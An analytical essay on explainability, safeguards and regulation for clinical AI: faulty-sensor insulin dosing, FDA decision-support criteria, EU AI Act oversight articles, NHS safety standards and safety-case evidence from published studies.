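The nurse knows the woman has been asleep since eleven. Glucose can rise overnight after surgery, but this rise is steep for someone who hasn't eaten, and the whole increase in insulin depends on one sensor that nobody has checked for more than five hours. A finger-prick test takes about a minute and gives 106. She switches the pump to manual, sets it back to 1.0, arranges a new sensor, and keeps checking for low glucose over the next few hours.

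The cause alone might not have helped her. "Insulin raised because glucose is high" accurately describes why the controller acted and sounds sensible, just as "normal lactate" did when the software had filled in a value that nobody measured. Seeing the cause next to the missing meal and the old finger-prick reading gives her a reason to suspect the sensor. Even then, a busy nurse could assume that the patient had eaten a snack.

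### Safeguards that don't wait for a person

Relying on a nurse walking past at 2:40 would be unwise. The table shows where the woman's glucose would be heading by 3:40 under various safeguards, given the same assumptions.

| Safeguard | What happens | Heading for (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Insulin keeps flowing at the raised rate | 30 |
| Suspend insulin when the sensor reads low | Never triggers, because the sensor reads high | 30 |
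| Reject jumps of more than 40 mg/dL in five minutes | Never triggers, because the reading climbs by 15 | 30 |
| Limit the rate to 2.0 units an hour | Slows the overdose | 45 |
| Limit surplus insulin to 1 unit until someone does a finger-prick | Pump returns to 1.0 at about 2:50 | 70 |
| Nurse reads the fuller display at 2:40 and checks | Nurse returns the pump to 1.0 | 78 |
| Second sensor; fall back to 1.0 if the two differ by 50 mg/dL | Pump returns to 1.0 at about 2:17 | 101 |

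Suspending insulin when a glucose reading is low is a standard protection and one of the requirements Bagheri and colleagues collected, but it fails here because it relies on the faulty sensor. The 40 mg/dL limit on how much glucose can change in five minutes also comes from their work. It would catch a sudden large jump but miss a steady drift.

The second sensor works best in this case, but only if its errors are independent of the first's. Paracetamol, for example, makes some glucose sensors read high, and two sensors of an affected model would both read high in the same patient. A second sensor is also another device that can fail and set off alarms.

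Limits can also cause harm. If the woman really had eaten and her glucose was 230, a cap on surplus insulin would leave her undertreated until someone did the test, though for one night that is clearly the better mistake. The FDA recommends considering limits on the dose, on its rate of change, and on the total, including any drug the body has not yet responded to. A simpler limit is that a machine that mixes oxygen and anaesthetic gas should never deliver less than 21% oxygen, the level in ordinary air.

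When a safeguard trips, the device enters a fallback mode, which its designers chose in advance for when normal control is no longer safe. The right mode depends on the treatment. An opioid pump can often just stop, but stopping norepinephrine suddenly could kill the man with septic shock, so his pump should keep giving a steady dose and alert a clinician. For the woman, continuing the last dose would be wrong because that dose was the error.

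So I think the explanation is most valuable just after one of these safeguards has acted. By then the pump has returned to a safe rate and the nurse has time to think. She needs to know that two sensors disagree and that a finger-prick test will show which is right.

### Have such displays been tested?

Studies that measure whether an explanation helps people supervise a running pump or ventilator are hard to find. I know of no published trial that compared a display like the woman's with a basic one and counted how many sensor faults clinicians caught.

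Festor and colleagues came closest to testing this in a simulated ward study, where they asked physicians whether they would stop a dose that a machine was about to deliver. But the study had no group without explanations, and each physician had a recommendation in front of them and several minutes to consider it. The study shows how well physicians judge a dose when asked to, but the main difficulty for a supervisor is that nobody prompts them to make that judgment. The pig experiment does not address this problem because caregivers could not intervene in the treatment.

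Researchers could test the displays properly with virtual patients, which are sets of equations for how a body responds to treatment. Engineers already use them to check controllers. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* describes generating many virtual patients with different characteristics to see how a controller performs on each. The FDA notes that manufacturers can connect a real device to a virtual patient for tests with users. Researchers could give half of a group of nurses the basic display and half the fuller one, let the sensor drift, and record who checks it before the virtual patient's glucose falls below 70 mg/dL. They would also need sessions with no fault, to count how often each group takes over needlessly.

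Such a test would still overestimate the nurses' performance, since anyone who spends an hour in a simulator expects something to go wrong. The FDA accepts that simulations may not predict this kind of error and that some testing may have to happen during real use.

### What the device standards cover

The international standard for these controllers is IEC 60601-1-10, *Medical electrical equipment* (International Electrotechnical Commission, 2007). Its scope includes neural networks, so it covers learned controllers. Its usability clause lists current values for the operator: the target, the controller's output and the measurement under control. The IEC amendment of 2020 adds any other patient measurement that the controller uses. In one of its examples, a newborn's oxygen controller uses pulse rate to adjust how strongly it reacts. If the display didn't show the pulse rate, a nurse could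 see the same oxygen reading produce two different responses and not know why.

These values show what the system is doing, but staff have to work out why. The FDA guidance goes further and recommends "operational transparency", which includes telling users why the device has changed mode and warning them when it is close to a limit or can no longer control the patient safely. It gives the example of a pump that has run at its maximum rate for longer than expected without reaching the target. Like most FDA guidance, it is not binding.

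The FDA's most demanding recommendation is that, if the instructions rely on a user to recognise danger and step in, the manufacturer should provide test results showing that this adequately controls the risk. The manufacturer would have to show that users notice the problem and respond, which a clear explanation on the screen does not establish by itself. The FDA also suggests letting trainees experience complacency and automation failures in practice sessions, which seems to be better preparation than a warning in a manual.

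The FDA's guidance says the agency does not intend to give specific recommendations on machine learning, and it invites companies to discuss their plans. It asks manufacturers to describe the model, its training, and how well the patients in the data represent those the device will treat, but it does not specify what a neural network's display should explain to a nurse.

### An assurance case for an artificial pancreas

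Bagheri and colleagues show how hard it can be to justify trust in a learned part of the loop. They built a safety assurance case for the software that controls an artificial pancreas. They argued separately that the dosing is safe if the glucose predictions are accurate, and that the predictions are good enough. They developed only the second argument in detail.

Their requirements for the dosing part include stopping at a maximum amount and interrupting safely when control is no longer trustworthy. Another requirement, as printed, has the controller give additional insulin while glucose is below target. That would be dangerous, and presumably a "not" is missing, so these documents also need a reader with clinical knowledge.

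For the prediction part, the team trained a small neural network on data from a simulator. They simulated 30 virtual patients for 40 days each, then removed ten whose records contained impossible negative glucose values. The network uses an hour of glucose readings, insulin doses and meals to predict glucose over the next 30 minutes. Its typical error was 3.03 mg/dL, far below the 12 mg/dL they had set as acceptable.

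Then they checked whether the network had learned basic physiology, such as that a large meal raises glucose and insulin lowers it. They used formal verification, which tests mathematically whether a rule holds for every input in a given range, including inputs that never appeared in the data. At first, the network broke every rule they checked.

The team then narrowed the ranges and adjusted the thresholds by trial and error until some rules held. One rule required predicted glucose to exceed 200 half an hour after a meal of a certain size. It held when every reading in the past hour was exactly 180, but failed when the readings could range from 180 to 183. A larger network passed in both cases but failed an insulin rule that the small one had passed. One check on the larger network took 16 days.

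The passes are weaker evidence because the thresholds were chosen after the failures were seen, and Bagheri and colleagues say that doctors should help set them. Some of the initial failures may also have occurred because the thresholds were too strict. Bagheri and colleagues are still right that a low average error does not show that a model is correct. In their data, 99.75% of the samples were in the normal range and only 0.11% were low. If the test data had the same mix, the network could have been wrong by 50 mg/dL on every low reading, and those errors would have made up less than a third of its total squared error.

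A supervisor would see none of this, because if a pump drew its predicted course from such a network, the line on the screen would look as smooth and plausible as any other. The verification results are a kind of global explanation, useful to developers before release. However, the team could not trace a broken rule back to its origin in the network and lists this as an open problem. The team also assumes that the other components, including the sensor, are safe, so its argument does not cover the fault that nearly harmed the woman on the surgical ward.

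## Do regulators accept explanation as a safeguard in urgent care?

In the United States, a good explanation can reduce the amount of checking regulators require before hospitals can use a product, provided the clinician has time to think. The FDA makes no such allowance for urgent decisions, because it doubts that anyone will use the explanation when time is short. This conflicts with the argument from urgency, in which the shortage of time is a reason to explain.

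### The four criteria

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. As the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out, software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements.
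2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

The first criterion rules out many hospital tools, no matter what explanation they offer. A model that reads chest X-rays fails it. A model that analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings also fails, because the FDA counts repeated measurements as a pattern. The FDA treats a single blood pressure or lactate result as ordinary medical information.

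Explanations matter for the fourth criterion, but the "basis" of a recommendation includes much more than the inputs that raised a score. The FDA recommends telling clinicians what the software is for, which inputs it needs, how the developers built and tested it, and which patients were in the data. The software should also flag missing, corrupted or unexpected data for the individual patient. A warning about missing data would have helped the man whose unmeasured lactate became a "normal" 1.4 more than any attribution.

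In 2026 the FDA added advice to avoid information overload by putting the most relevant information first and keeping the detail available. The intensive care staff in Bristol asked for something similar.

Software can lose its exemption if it gives clinicians inadequate information, even when the decision isn't urgent. In one FDA example, software suggests follow-up options after a routine mammogram. The developers trained it on 100,000 cases, and the clinician has plenty of time, but the software doesn't adequately disclose its inputs or show which variables mattered most. Clinicians also can't tell whether the developers tested it on separate data. The FDA therefore regards it as a device.

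### When there is no time for a review

In the FDA's view, software intended for a critical, time-sensitive task does not meet the fourth criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of the recommendation. Better explanations don't change this, because the FDA presumes that the review won't happen and so doesn't assess the quality of the material provided for it.

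The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January with a version that corrected leftover wording tying urgency to the third criterion. In the webinar *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), FDA presenters explained that under the 2022 guidance, software for urgent decisions failed the third criterion because it did not count as merely supporting a clinician, and the fourth because the clinician lacked time for a review. The 2026 guidance keeps only the lack of time as a reason.

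Urgent software fails wherever the urgency test is placed, but the test's position matters more because of a leniency the FDA also introduced in 2026. Software that gives a single output, such as one risk score, still fails the third criterion. But if only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria, the FDA now intends to exercise "enforcement discretion", so the software legally remains a device but the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements. Software for urgent decisions can't benefit, because it also fails the fourth criterion.

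The FDA illustrates the difference with pairs of similar products:

| Enforcement discretion | Regulated as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Does the same for the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury, when the patient may need immediate treatment |
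| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation |

In the first pair, a doctor could look at the same four items with the same explanation beside them, and the software would be under active regulation in one case but not in the other. The difference is how soon the doctor has to act. A patient with a high ten-year risk can come back next week to discuss a statin, but a patient who may have a heart attack tonight can't wait while the doctor reads a validation study.

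The FDA explicitly lists sepsis alerts as devices. Software that analyses a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and raises an alarm fails both the third and fourth criteria for exemption from device regulation. The alert would still be a device even if a nurse could read the reasons for it in a few seconds.

In its guidance, the FDA neither forbids explanations in urgent software nor calls them worthless. A device's maker may include an explanation in the design but can't use it as a substitute for meeting the FDA's device requirements, which can include clearance or approval before sale. The guidance isn't binding, but it shows how the agency intends to apply the law.

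### Where "time-critical" begins

The FDA has not defined "time-critical". Covington, a law firm that advises on device regulation, notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the same uncertainty existed in 2022 and that the overall approach to urgent software hasn't changed.

The examples don't make the boundary clear either, because software that uses daily data about patients who may be quite ill can be treated differently. Software that uses daily readings to predict whether a heart failure patient will need to be admitted to hospital counts as time-critical, even though admission could presumably be days away. Software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood test and suggests several options for intravenous fluids meets the first three criteria, and could be exempt if it also meets the fourth.

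At a town hall in March 2026, the agency's staff made the boundary less rigid but not much clearer. According to the transcript, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the 24-hour cardiovascular predictor isn't exempt because there isn't enough time to consider the basis of its recommendation. Other warnings of harm within 24 hours can be exempt if the clinician has time to consider them, and use in acute care doesn't by itself make software a device.

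One way to decide how much time is enough would be to test whether clinicians can review the recommendation and act on it before the patient comes to harm. The FDA hasn't adopted a test like this, and it would be hard to apply to sepsis, where there is no clear deadline for preventing harm.

Even under such a test, a product like the AI Clinician would probably remain a device. It recommends one dose, so it fails the third criterion. The new leniency applies only when a single option is clinically appropriate, which is probably not the case here because doctors still disagree about when to give more fluid and when to start a vasopressor.

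There is also a possible loophole, because the criteria depend on the software's intended use. A company could remove the alarm from a sepsis score and sell it as an aid to planning the morning ward round. FDA staff said at the town hall that even a score for intensive care patients could fall under enforcement discretion if it isn't meant to drive time-critical decisions and meets the other conditions. But nothing on the screen would stop a doctor from using the same score to make an urgent decision overnight.

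### The FDA's reasoning and its critics

The FDA bases its position on automation bias, which it says increases in urgent situations because the user doesn't have time to consider other information properly.

The FDA cites thin evidence for treating urgency as a special danger. In *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the law firm Cooley objects that the agency still relies on a single 2004 article, published by the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Cooley adds that the FDA's view is controversial because physicians make urgent decisions throughout their careers. The Senate HELP Committee had already asked the agency, in its *Letter to FDA on Clinical Decision Support* (2024), what it had reviewed on automation bias and whether it had reports of any effect on patient safety.

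Cooley is right about the citation. Newer experiments show strong automation bias among clinicians, but the main ones didn't put participants under real time pressure, so they can't show that urgency makes it worse. The Copenhagen trial did involve real emergencies, but dispatchers tended to ignore the alerts, which is nearly the opposite problem.

The objection that physicians are used to urgency is less convincing. An experienced emergency doctor may be excellent at deciding quickly and still have no time to find out how a developer validated a model. The fourth criterion concerns whether the doctor has time to find this out.

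The FDA may not need automation bias to make its case. If a review takes longer than the clinician has, the clinician can't do it, however inclined they are to trust the software. This also weakens an older legal objection. In BioWorld's *Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software as counter to intent*, the regulatory attorney Brad Thompson argued that the 2022 guidance goes beyond the statute by adding "time-critical decision making". He has a point about the third criterion, which doesn't mention time. The fourth doesn't mention time either, but it does require that the software be intended to enable a review, which is hard to do when the clinician has no time for one.

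A better objection is that the FDA treats all sepsis alarms alike, even though clinicians can do most of the review before the emergency. The software's purpose, training data and test results are the same for every patient. Some alerts also come early enough to leave time for the rest of the review, as many of the correct alerts from Epic's second sepsis model did. But a patient who is already deteriorating when the alarm goes off may not have that time, and the maker can't know in advance which patients will have it.

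The exemption for slower decisions deserves at least as much criticism. The FDA assumes that clinicians who can review a recommendation won't rely primarily on it. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study of respiratory failure weren't facing a live emergency, yet heat maps recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost to biased predictions. Software that reads X-rays would fail the first criterion anyway, but clinicians probably don't review a list of blood tests much more critically. The FDA says that developers may need usability testing to show that they meet the fourth criterion, but when its staff were asked at the town hall what testing would be enough, they had no specific recommendations. A product could therefore qualify for the exemption by supplying good information, even if nobody has measured whether doctors use it to reject bad advice.

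### The European Union

European law has no equivalent of the fourth criterion. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the risk class of decision support software depends mainly on how badly a wrong decision could hurt the patient, and a clear explanation doesn't lower it. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally falls into a class that requires an outside body to assess it. That requirement makes a medical AI system "high-risk" under the Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, which adds further duties.

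Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, known risks and limitations. They must also cover its ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". A hospital could therefore receive a black-box system that doesn't explain individual predictions, as long as it is transparent enough in other ways for staff to interpret and use the output properly. The article also doesn't require explanations to be faithful to the model.

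Article 14 covers human oversight. The people supervising a system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it isn't working properly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available
- disregard or override the output, or decide not to use the system at all
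- interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state.

Explanations can help with the first three, but the last two need controls that work.

Neither article has a special rule for urgent decisions. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so an assessor could reasonably object to a display that takes a minute to read when the nurse has ten seconds. Being aware of automation bias wouldn't give the nurse time to read it. The act doesn't specify whether such a display is acceptable.

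Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a "right to explanation" to the person affected by a decision, such as the patient, and not to the clinician using the software. The organisation that used the AI system must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It is narrower than people often assume, and doesn't entitle the patient to an account of how the model calculated its output.

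Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the act. Medical devices are high-risk through the product laws in Annex I instead, so a ward patient has no Article 86 right merely because a sepsis alert was a high-risk device. But Annex III does include systems that classify emergency calls, set priorities for dispatching ambulances, or triage emergency patients. If a dispatcher used software like Copenhagen's, the caller could therefore have a right to an explanation afterwards, but this would not help the dispatcher during the call.

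The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, also delayed the act's high-risk duties. They now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The later date governs AI that is high-risk because it is a medical device, so most bedside decision support has until August 2028 to comply with Articles 13 and 14. Systems already on the market by then will generally come under the duties only if their design changes significantly. The European Commission has separately proposed moving medical devices to a part of the act where most of these duties would not apply directly, so the August 2028 deadline may not hold. The Medical Device Regulation applies in the meantime.

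### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates AI software for clinical decision support under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, and the NHS's own clinical-safety standards also apply. The EU's AI Act does not apply there.

The MHRA's guidance on software makes a distinction somewhat like the American fourth criterion. Software that only gives a professional information, and leaves them to rely on their own knowledge, may not be a medical device, but software that performs a calculation or interprets data may be one if the professional doesn't review the underlying data. The guidance has no separate rule for urgent decisions. A sepsis model calculates a risk, so it would probably be a device however good its explanations were.

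The MHRA has addressed explanations mostly through published principles. In 2021 it joined the FDA and Health Canada in advising developers to consider how well people can interpret a model's output, and to focus on how the clinician and the software perform together more than on the model alone. In 2024 the three regulators published transparency principles, which recommend communicating a model's logic when it is available and giving users information when they need it in their work. These principles aren't binding and don't make explanations a condition of approval.

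The 2021 principle about joint performance is probably the most useful for urgent care, because it would let a developer leave out an explanation that makes clinicians slower or more likely to trust wrong advice. To apply it, a developer would have to test clinicians with wrong advice and under time pressure. The MHRA's expert group began testing with wrong advice in a small pilot study. In 2025 the agency set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare, so the British position may well change.

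## What can explanations contribute to a safety case?

A regulator's decision to let a company sell a sepsis alert doesn't settle whether the alert is safe on a ward where one nurse looks after a dozen patients at night. A hospital can answer that question with a safety case, which covers one stated use and setting.

### Claims, evidence and the hazard log

A safety case starts with a broad claim, such as "this alert is acceptably safe on our surgical wards". The argument breaks it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to test, for example "the alert reaches a nurse within two minutes". Evidence, such as timings from a pilot, supports the narrow claims. The case must also state its assumptions, because a false assumption can invalidate the argument even when the evidence is sound. The two-minute claim might assume that someone on every shift carries a working pager. Bagheri and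 colleagues' case for an artificial pancreas assumed that the glucose sensor worked.

Many of the narrow claims come from a hazard log, a running list of what could go wrong. Each entry gives a hazard, its causes, its likelihood and severity, and what the organisation does to control it. An entry for the sepsis alert might read:

- **Hazard:** a patient with sepsis gets no alert.
- **Cause:** the software fills in a normal value for a lactate that nobody measured.
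- **Control:** the screen shows "lactate not measured" and the risk if lactate were high.
- **Evidence:** a test on 200 old records with the lactate removed.

The control becomes a safety requirement, and the safety case has to show that the software meets it. The four dangerous dosing situations that Festor and colleagues defined for the AI Clinician could also each be an entry in the hazard log. The log is updated after release, so a new incident can add a hazard and require part of the safety case to be reconsidered.

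### A model for taking patients off a ventilator

The most detailed attempt to put explanations into a safety case is *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021). The paper's model predicts whether an intensive care patient will be ready within the next hour to have their breathing tube removed (extubation). Staff who remove the tube too early may have to put it back urgently, while waiting too long causes the patient needless discomfort and a continuing risk of pneumonia.

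Jia and colleagues trained a convolutional neural network on 25 inputs from MIMIC-III, the database behind the AI Clinician. Its AUROC was 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression and 0.808 for a single decision tree. They say developers should prefer a readable model when it performs about as well, but here the gap was large, so they chose the network. A random forest, which combines many trees, scored 0.748. Forests seldom do worse than a single tree, so the competing models may have needed more tuning. If they did, the network's real lead is smaller.

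They then used three explanation methods, each for a different purpose.

**Finding harmful training examples.** The team wasn't sure whether to train on patients whose extubation had failed, meaning that staff had to replace the tube within 48 hours. They trained one network with these patients and one without, and picked at random a test case on which the two disagreed. The network trained without them correctly predicted that the patient still needed the ventilator. To see which training examples had misled the other network, they used influence functions:

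influence of z on t = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example, t is the test case, and L is the loss, or prediction error. ∇L describes how the loss changes as the model's weights change, and H describes the curvature of the total training loss. A positive result means giving z more weight in training would worsen the prediction for t. The formula estimates this effect without deleting each example in turn and retraining the network.

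Three of the 15 most harmful examples came from patients with failed extubations. The most influential examples from such patients were more often harmful than helpful. The team therefore left these patients out of the training data.

Leaving these patients out is reasonable, since the records may show them as ready when they weren't. But the evidence for doing so is thin. Extubation fails in very roughly 10% to 20% of patients, so a list of 15 could include two or three failures by chance, and the team examined only one test case. Leaving these patients out also means that the network never learns from patients who suffered the harm it is supposed to prevent. A full safety case would need to test the network on them separately.

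Explanations can help check a model's inputs against medical knowledge. The team used DeepLIFT, a feature-attribution method, and averaged the results over the whole dataset. DeepLIFT compares the activity of each part of a network with its activity for a reference input. The five highest-scoring inputs were the patient's level of sedation or agitation, the oxygen concentration, the ventilator mode, and two airway pressures. Ethnicity, gender and age scored close to zero. These results agreed with the medical literature and with the clinicians the team consulted.

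The reference input set every variable to its lowest recorded value. Nobody could survive with the lowest heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen level in the database, so the ranking is based on how real patients differ from an impossible one. A different reference might have changed the ranking.

**Testing robustness with counterfactuals.** For one 78-year-old woman, the network gave a score of 0.93, where anything above 0.5 means that ventilation should continue. The software looked for changes that would bring the score below 0.5 and found three sets. All three included these changes:

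| Input | Actual patient | First set | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure left in the lungs after each breath | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Trial of breathing with little or no help | No result | Completed | Completed | Completed |
| Ventilator mode | Original | Different | Different | Different |
| Total inputs changed | | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Network's score | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.36 |

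The smallest number of changes in any of the counterfactuals was five, which Jia and colleagues take as a sign of robustness because an error in a single measurement would be unlikely to reverse the prediction. They add that one patient isn't enough to establish this. Three counterfactuals also can't rule out a smaller set of changes that the search missed. A model that ignored its inputs would be perfectly robust by this measure.

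The counterfactuals also raise a more serious concern, that the network may be predicting the doctors' decision as much as the patient's condition. Staff lower the pressure, change the mode and run a breathing trial when they already think a patient may be ready. Epic's first sepsis model seemed to pick up on clinicians' suspicions in a similar way. A doctor whose patient has just passed a breathing trial has little need for software to suggest extubation. Jia and colleagues note that clinicians control the ventilator mode, but treat its high rank as support for the model, although the ranking is consistent with either interpretation. Researchers could test which is right by measuring the network's accuracy only in patients whose weaning hasn't begun.

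### Where the results enter the argument

The team drew its safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram in which boxes hold claims and lines connect them to the evidence. A diamond marks a claim that needs more work. The top claim is that the model meets one safety requirement, "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely". Below it, the argument follows the stages of development.

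| Claim | Evidence | What the team marks as unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| The data are suitable | None in this study | The whole claim |
| The choice of algorithm weighs performance against explainability | AUROC comparison | Nothing |
| Training reflects the safety requirement | Influence functions | Other training choices |
| The software is technically sound | None in this study | The whole claim |
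| The model performs well | AUROC comparison | Nothing |
| The model is robust | Counterfactuals | Results for more patients |
| The model relies on clinically valid associations | DeepLIFT ranking, literature and clinicians' opinions | Nothing |

Explanation methods supply evidence for three of the seven claims. They can't show, for example, that the software gives the same output each time it receives the same input, which requires ordinary software testing. The requirement also doesn't define "timely" numerically, so it is hard to say what result would have shown that the model failed.

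Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable in a safety case but can't assure safety by themselves. They say their evidence doesn't justify using the network on patients, and that clinical trials will often be necessary. They accept that an explanation can't justify a model's behaviour, and leave clinicians to judge whether that behaviour is justified. This is reasonable but incomplete, because clinicians who see a plausible ranking may approve it too easily. The ventilator mode is a good example. A reviewer assigned to argue against the safety case would help.

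The same team also suggests plotting a system's scores for performance, data management, robustness, explainability, user interface and other safety controls on the six axes of a hexagon, and using the enclosed area as a rough guide to safety. They hope to make this more formal. However, the area depends on the order of the axes. If a system scores 1 on three neighbouring axes and 0 on the others, the plot encloses some area, but if the 1s and 0s alternate, the area is zero. A high score for explainability could also offset a low one for robustness, which would be unacceptable in a safety case.

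### A safety case for a sepsis alert

Suppose a supplier offers a hospital a sepsis alert that shows the three inputs that most raised the patient's risk score. One hazard in the log is that a nurse might act on a wrong score, and the supplier's control is to show her the explanation. In the safety case, this control becomes the claim that clinicians will catch unsafe advice.

A screenshot shows only that the explanation exists. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians shown heat maps still did worse with a biased model than with no AI. A safety claim about the explanation needs data on how much nurses and doctors like the intended users rely on the alert, from tests that deliberately mix wrong advice with correct advice. *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* reports that participants in a 2025 workshop held by the MHRA, the British regulator, also wanted developers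 to test explanation tools carefully with users.

The test needs enough planted errors to give a precise estimate of the share staff catch. If staff reject 24 of 30, or 80%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 92%. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations with 20 unsafe ones, they would miss between two and eight. If they reject 240 of 300, the range narrows to between three and five. These intervals treat every decision as independent, so they would be wider if the same nurse made several decisions. The hospital should also test a group without explanations, because otherwise it can't tell whether the explanations made the difference.

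Patients who get no alert need a separate claim about routine checks.

Attribution can do more to test another kind of claim, such as "the model does not depend on a treatment already given". If antibiotics rank near the top across thousands of patients, the claim is probably false, and the developers know which input to examine. Even if antibiotics rank near the bottom, the claim may still be false, because other inputs can carry the same information. A new intravenous line, a pharmacist's review and several blood tests in quick succession might each receive a low attribution score, even though together they indicate that treatment has started.

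After the attribution, the developers can change only the antibiotics field in old records and see whether the score changes. They can also measure accuracy using only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics or cultures. This second test is better at detecting substitutes for that field, because the developers don't need to know in advance which inputs they are. But accuracy may also fall because patients are harder to identify early in their illness. Attribution can then help by showing whether the later predictions rely on signs of treatment or on worsening vital signs.

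| Claim | What an explanation adds | Evidence that could settle it | Assumption to check later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians will catch unsafe advice | A reason they can compare with the patient | Share of planted errors rejected, with and without explanations | Staff are no busier than in the test |
| The model does not depend on a treatment already given | A list of inputs to investigate | Accuracy before the first order, and tests that change one input | Doctors' ordering habits stay the same |
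| An unmeasured lactate does not suppress an alert | Very little, since it may list a "normal lactate" | Tests on records with the lactate removed | The laboratory system still labels missing results |
| The alert comes early enough to help | Nothing | Time from alert to treatment in a pilot | A nurse is free to respond |

### The NHS standards

In England, DCB0129 requires this kind of work from manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 requires it from the organisations that use the software. Under DCB0129, manufacturers must manage each clinical risk in proportion to its size, keep safety documents, and appoint a clinical safety officer. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* lists a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log as the evidence for compliance. This division is useful because a manufacturer can't know how many nurses a ward has at night. If the manufacturer's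 safety case relies on staff responding within 15 minutes, the hospital has to check that they can.

The current versions of the standards date from 2018. Health and care bodies must "have regard to" them, which usually means that they must consider them and have a good reason for departing from them, according to the supporting information for NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* overstates this duty when it tells developers that compliance is legally required. Parliament has since created a stronger duty to comply, in force since July 2025, and extended it to IT providers in February 2026. NHS England expects future versions to use these powers.

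Those versions are still some way off. NHS England started a review in December 2024, partly because of the risks of AI, according to Digital Health's *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review* (2024). All 11 focus groups it then held found important gaps in the standards, including the governance of AI. A public consultation closed on 11 September 2026, the date given in NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*. In early October, there was no sign of a published response.

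The standards already cover clinical decision support, including sepsis models that use machine learning, but they don't specify what evidence about a model's reasoning a safety case should contain. The consultation may not change that. In an optional part of the questionnaire, NHS England asks whether the implementation guidance should cover AI, but it says changes to the requirements themselves will probably come from a different part. That part has no specific question about AI, though respondents could propose a new requirement there.

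### Explanation evidence at five points

Gigiu, a nurse and independent researcher, proposes a way to fill the gap without adding new documents. His framework assigns explanation evidence to five points in the existing process:

| Point | Explanation evidence | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Which inputs the model relies on overall, and signs of bias | Hazard log |
| Validation and verification | Reasons for individual predictions, compared with clinical expectations | Risk management file |
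| Clinical evaluation | Whether clinicians can understand and use the explanations | Clinical evaluation report |
| Risk control | A summary that links explanation findings to the remaining risks | Safety case |
| Monitoring after release | Changes in explanations over time | Surveillance plan and reports |

This is one author's conceptual framework, which nobody has yet tested in a working hospital. In its simulated sepsis example, a SHAP summary shows that the model gives too much weight to age and white blood cell count and too little to lactate and breathing rate. The safety officer logs the risk that the model will miss unusual cases, the developers add data and retrain it, and new explanations show that the weights are more balanced.

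The first half of the example is a good use of explanation, because it turns a vague worry into a hazard that someone can test. The second half is less convincing, because a better-balanced chart doesn't show that the model now misses fewer patients, and the example gives no count of missed cases before and after retraining. Lactate might have ranked low because staff seldom measured it. Developers who retrain until the explanations look right could produce a model that agrees with clinicians' expectations but predicts no better.

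Gigiu partly guards against this. He says explanations should corroborate tests of performance, bias and safety, not replace them, and asks developers to report how stable the explanations are. But he also calls explanations core safety evidence, and for language models he accepts summaries of written reasoning, which can leave out whatever most influenced the answer. He suggests trying the framework first on lower-risk tools, in which he includes triage. Triage can determine who sees a doctor first in an emergency, and the EU's AI Act lists emergency triage as high-risk, so documentation software would be a safer start.

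A hospital could still adopt the table now as a filing system, but it would need to add a column for the test that confirms each explanation.

### Watching for explanation drift

The fifth point deals with explanation drift, a change over time in the reasons that a method gives for a model's outputs. Gigiu recommends tracking it and setting thresholds for review, but doesn't propose any values. One simple measure is:

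drift = ½ Σ |share of input i now − share of input i at release|

An input's share is its average attribution, ignoring plus and minus signs, divided by the total for all inputs. Suppose that at release lactate had 40% of the attribution, blood pressure 30%, pulse 20% and temperature 10%. Six months later, the shares are 20%, 35%, 30% and 15%. The differences add up to 40 points, and the drift is half of that, 20%.

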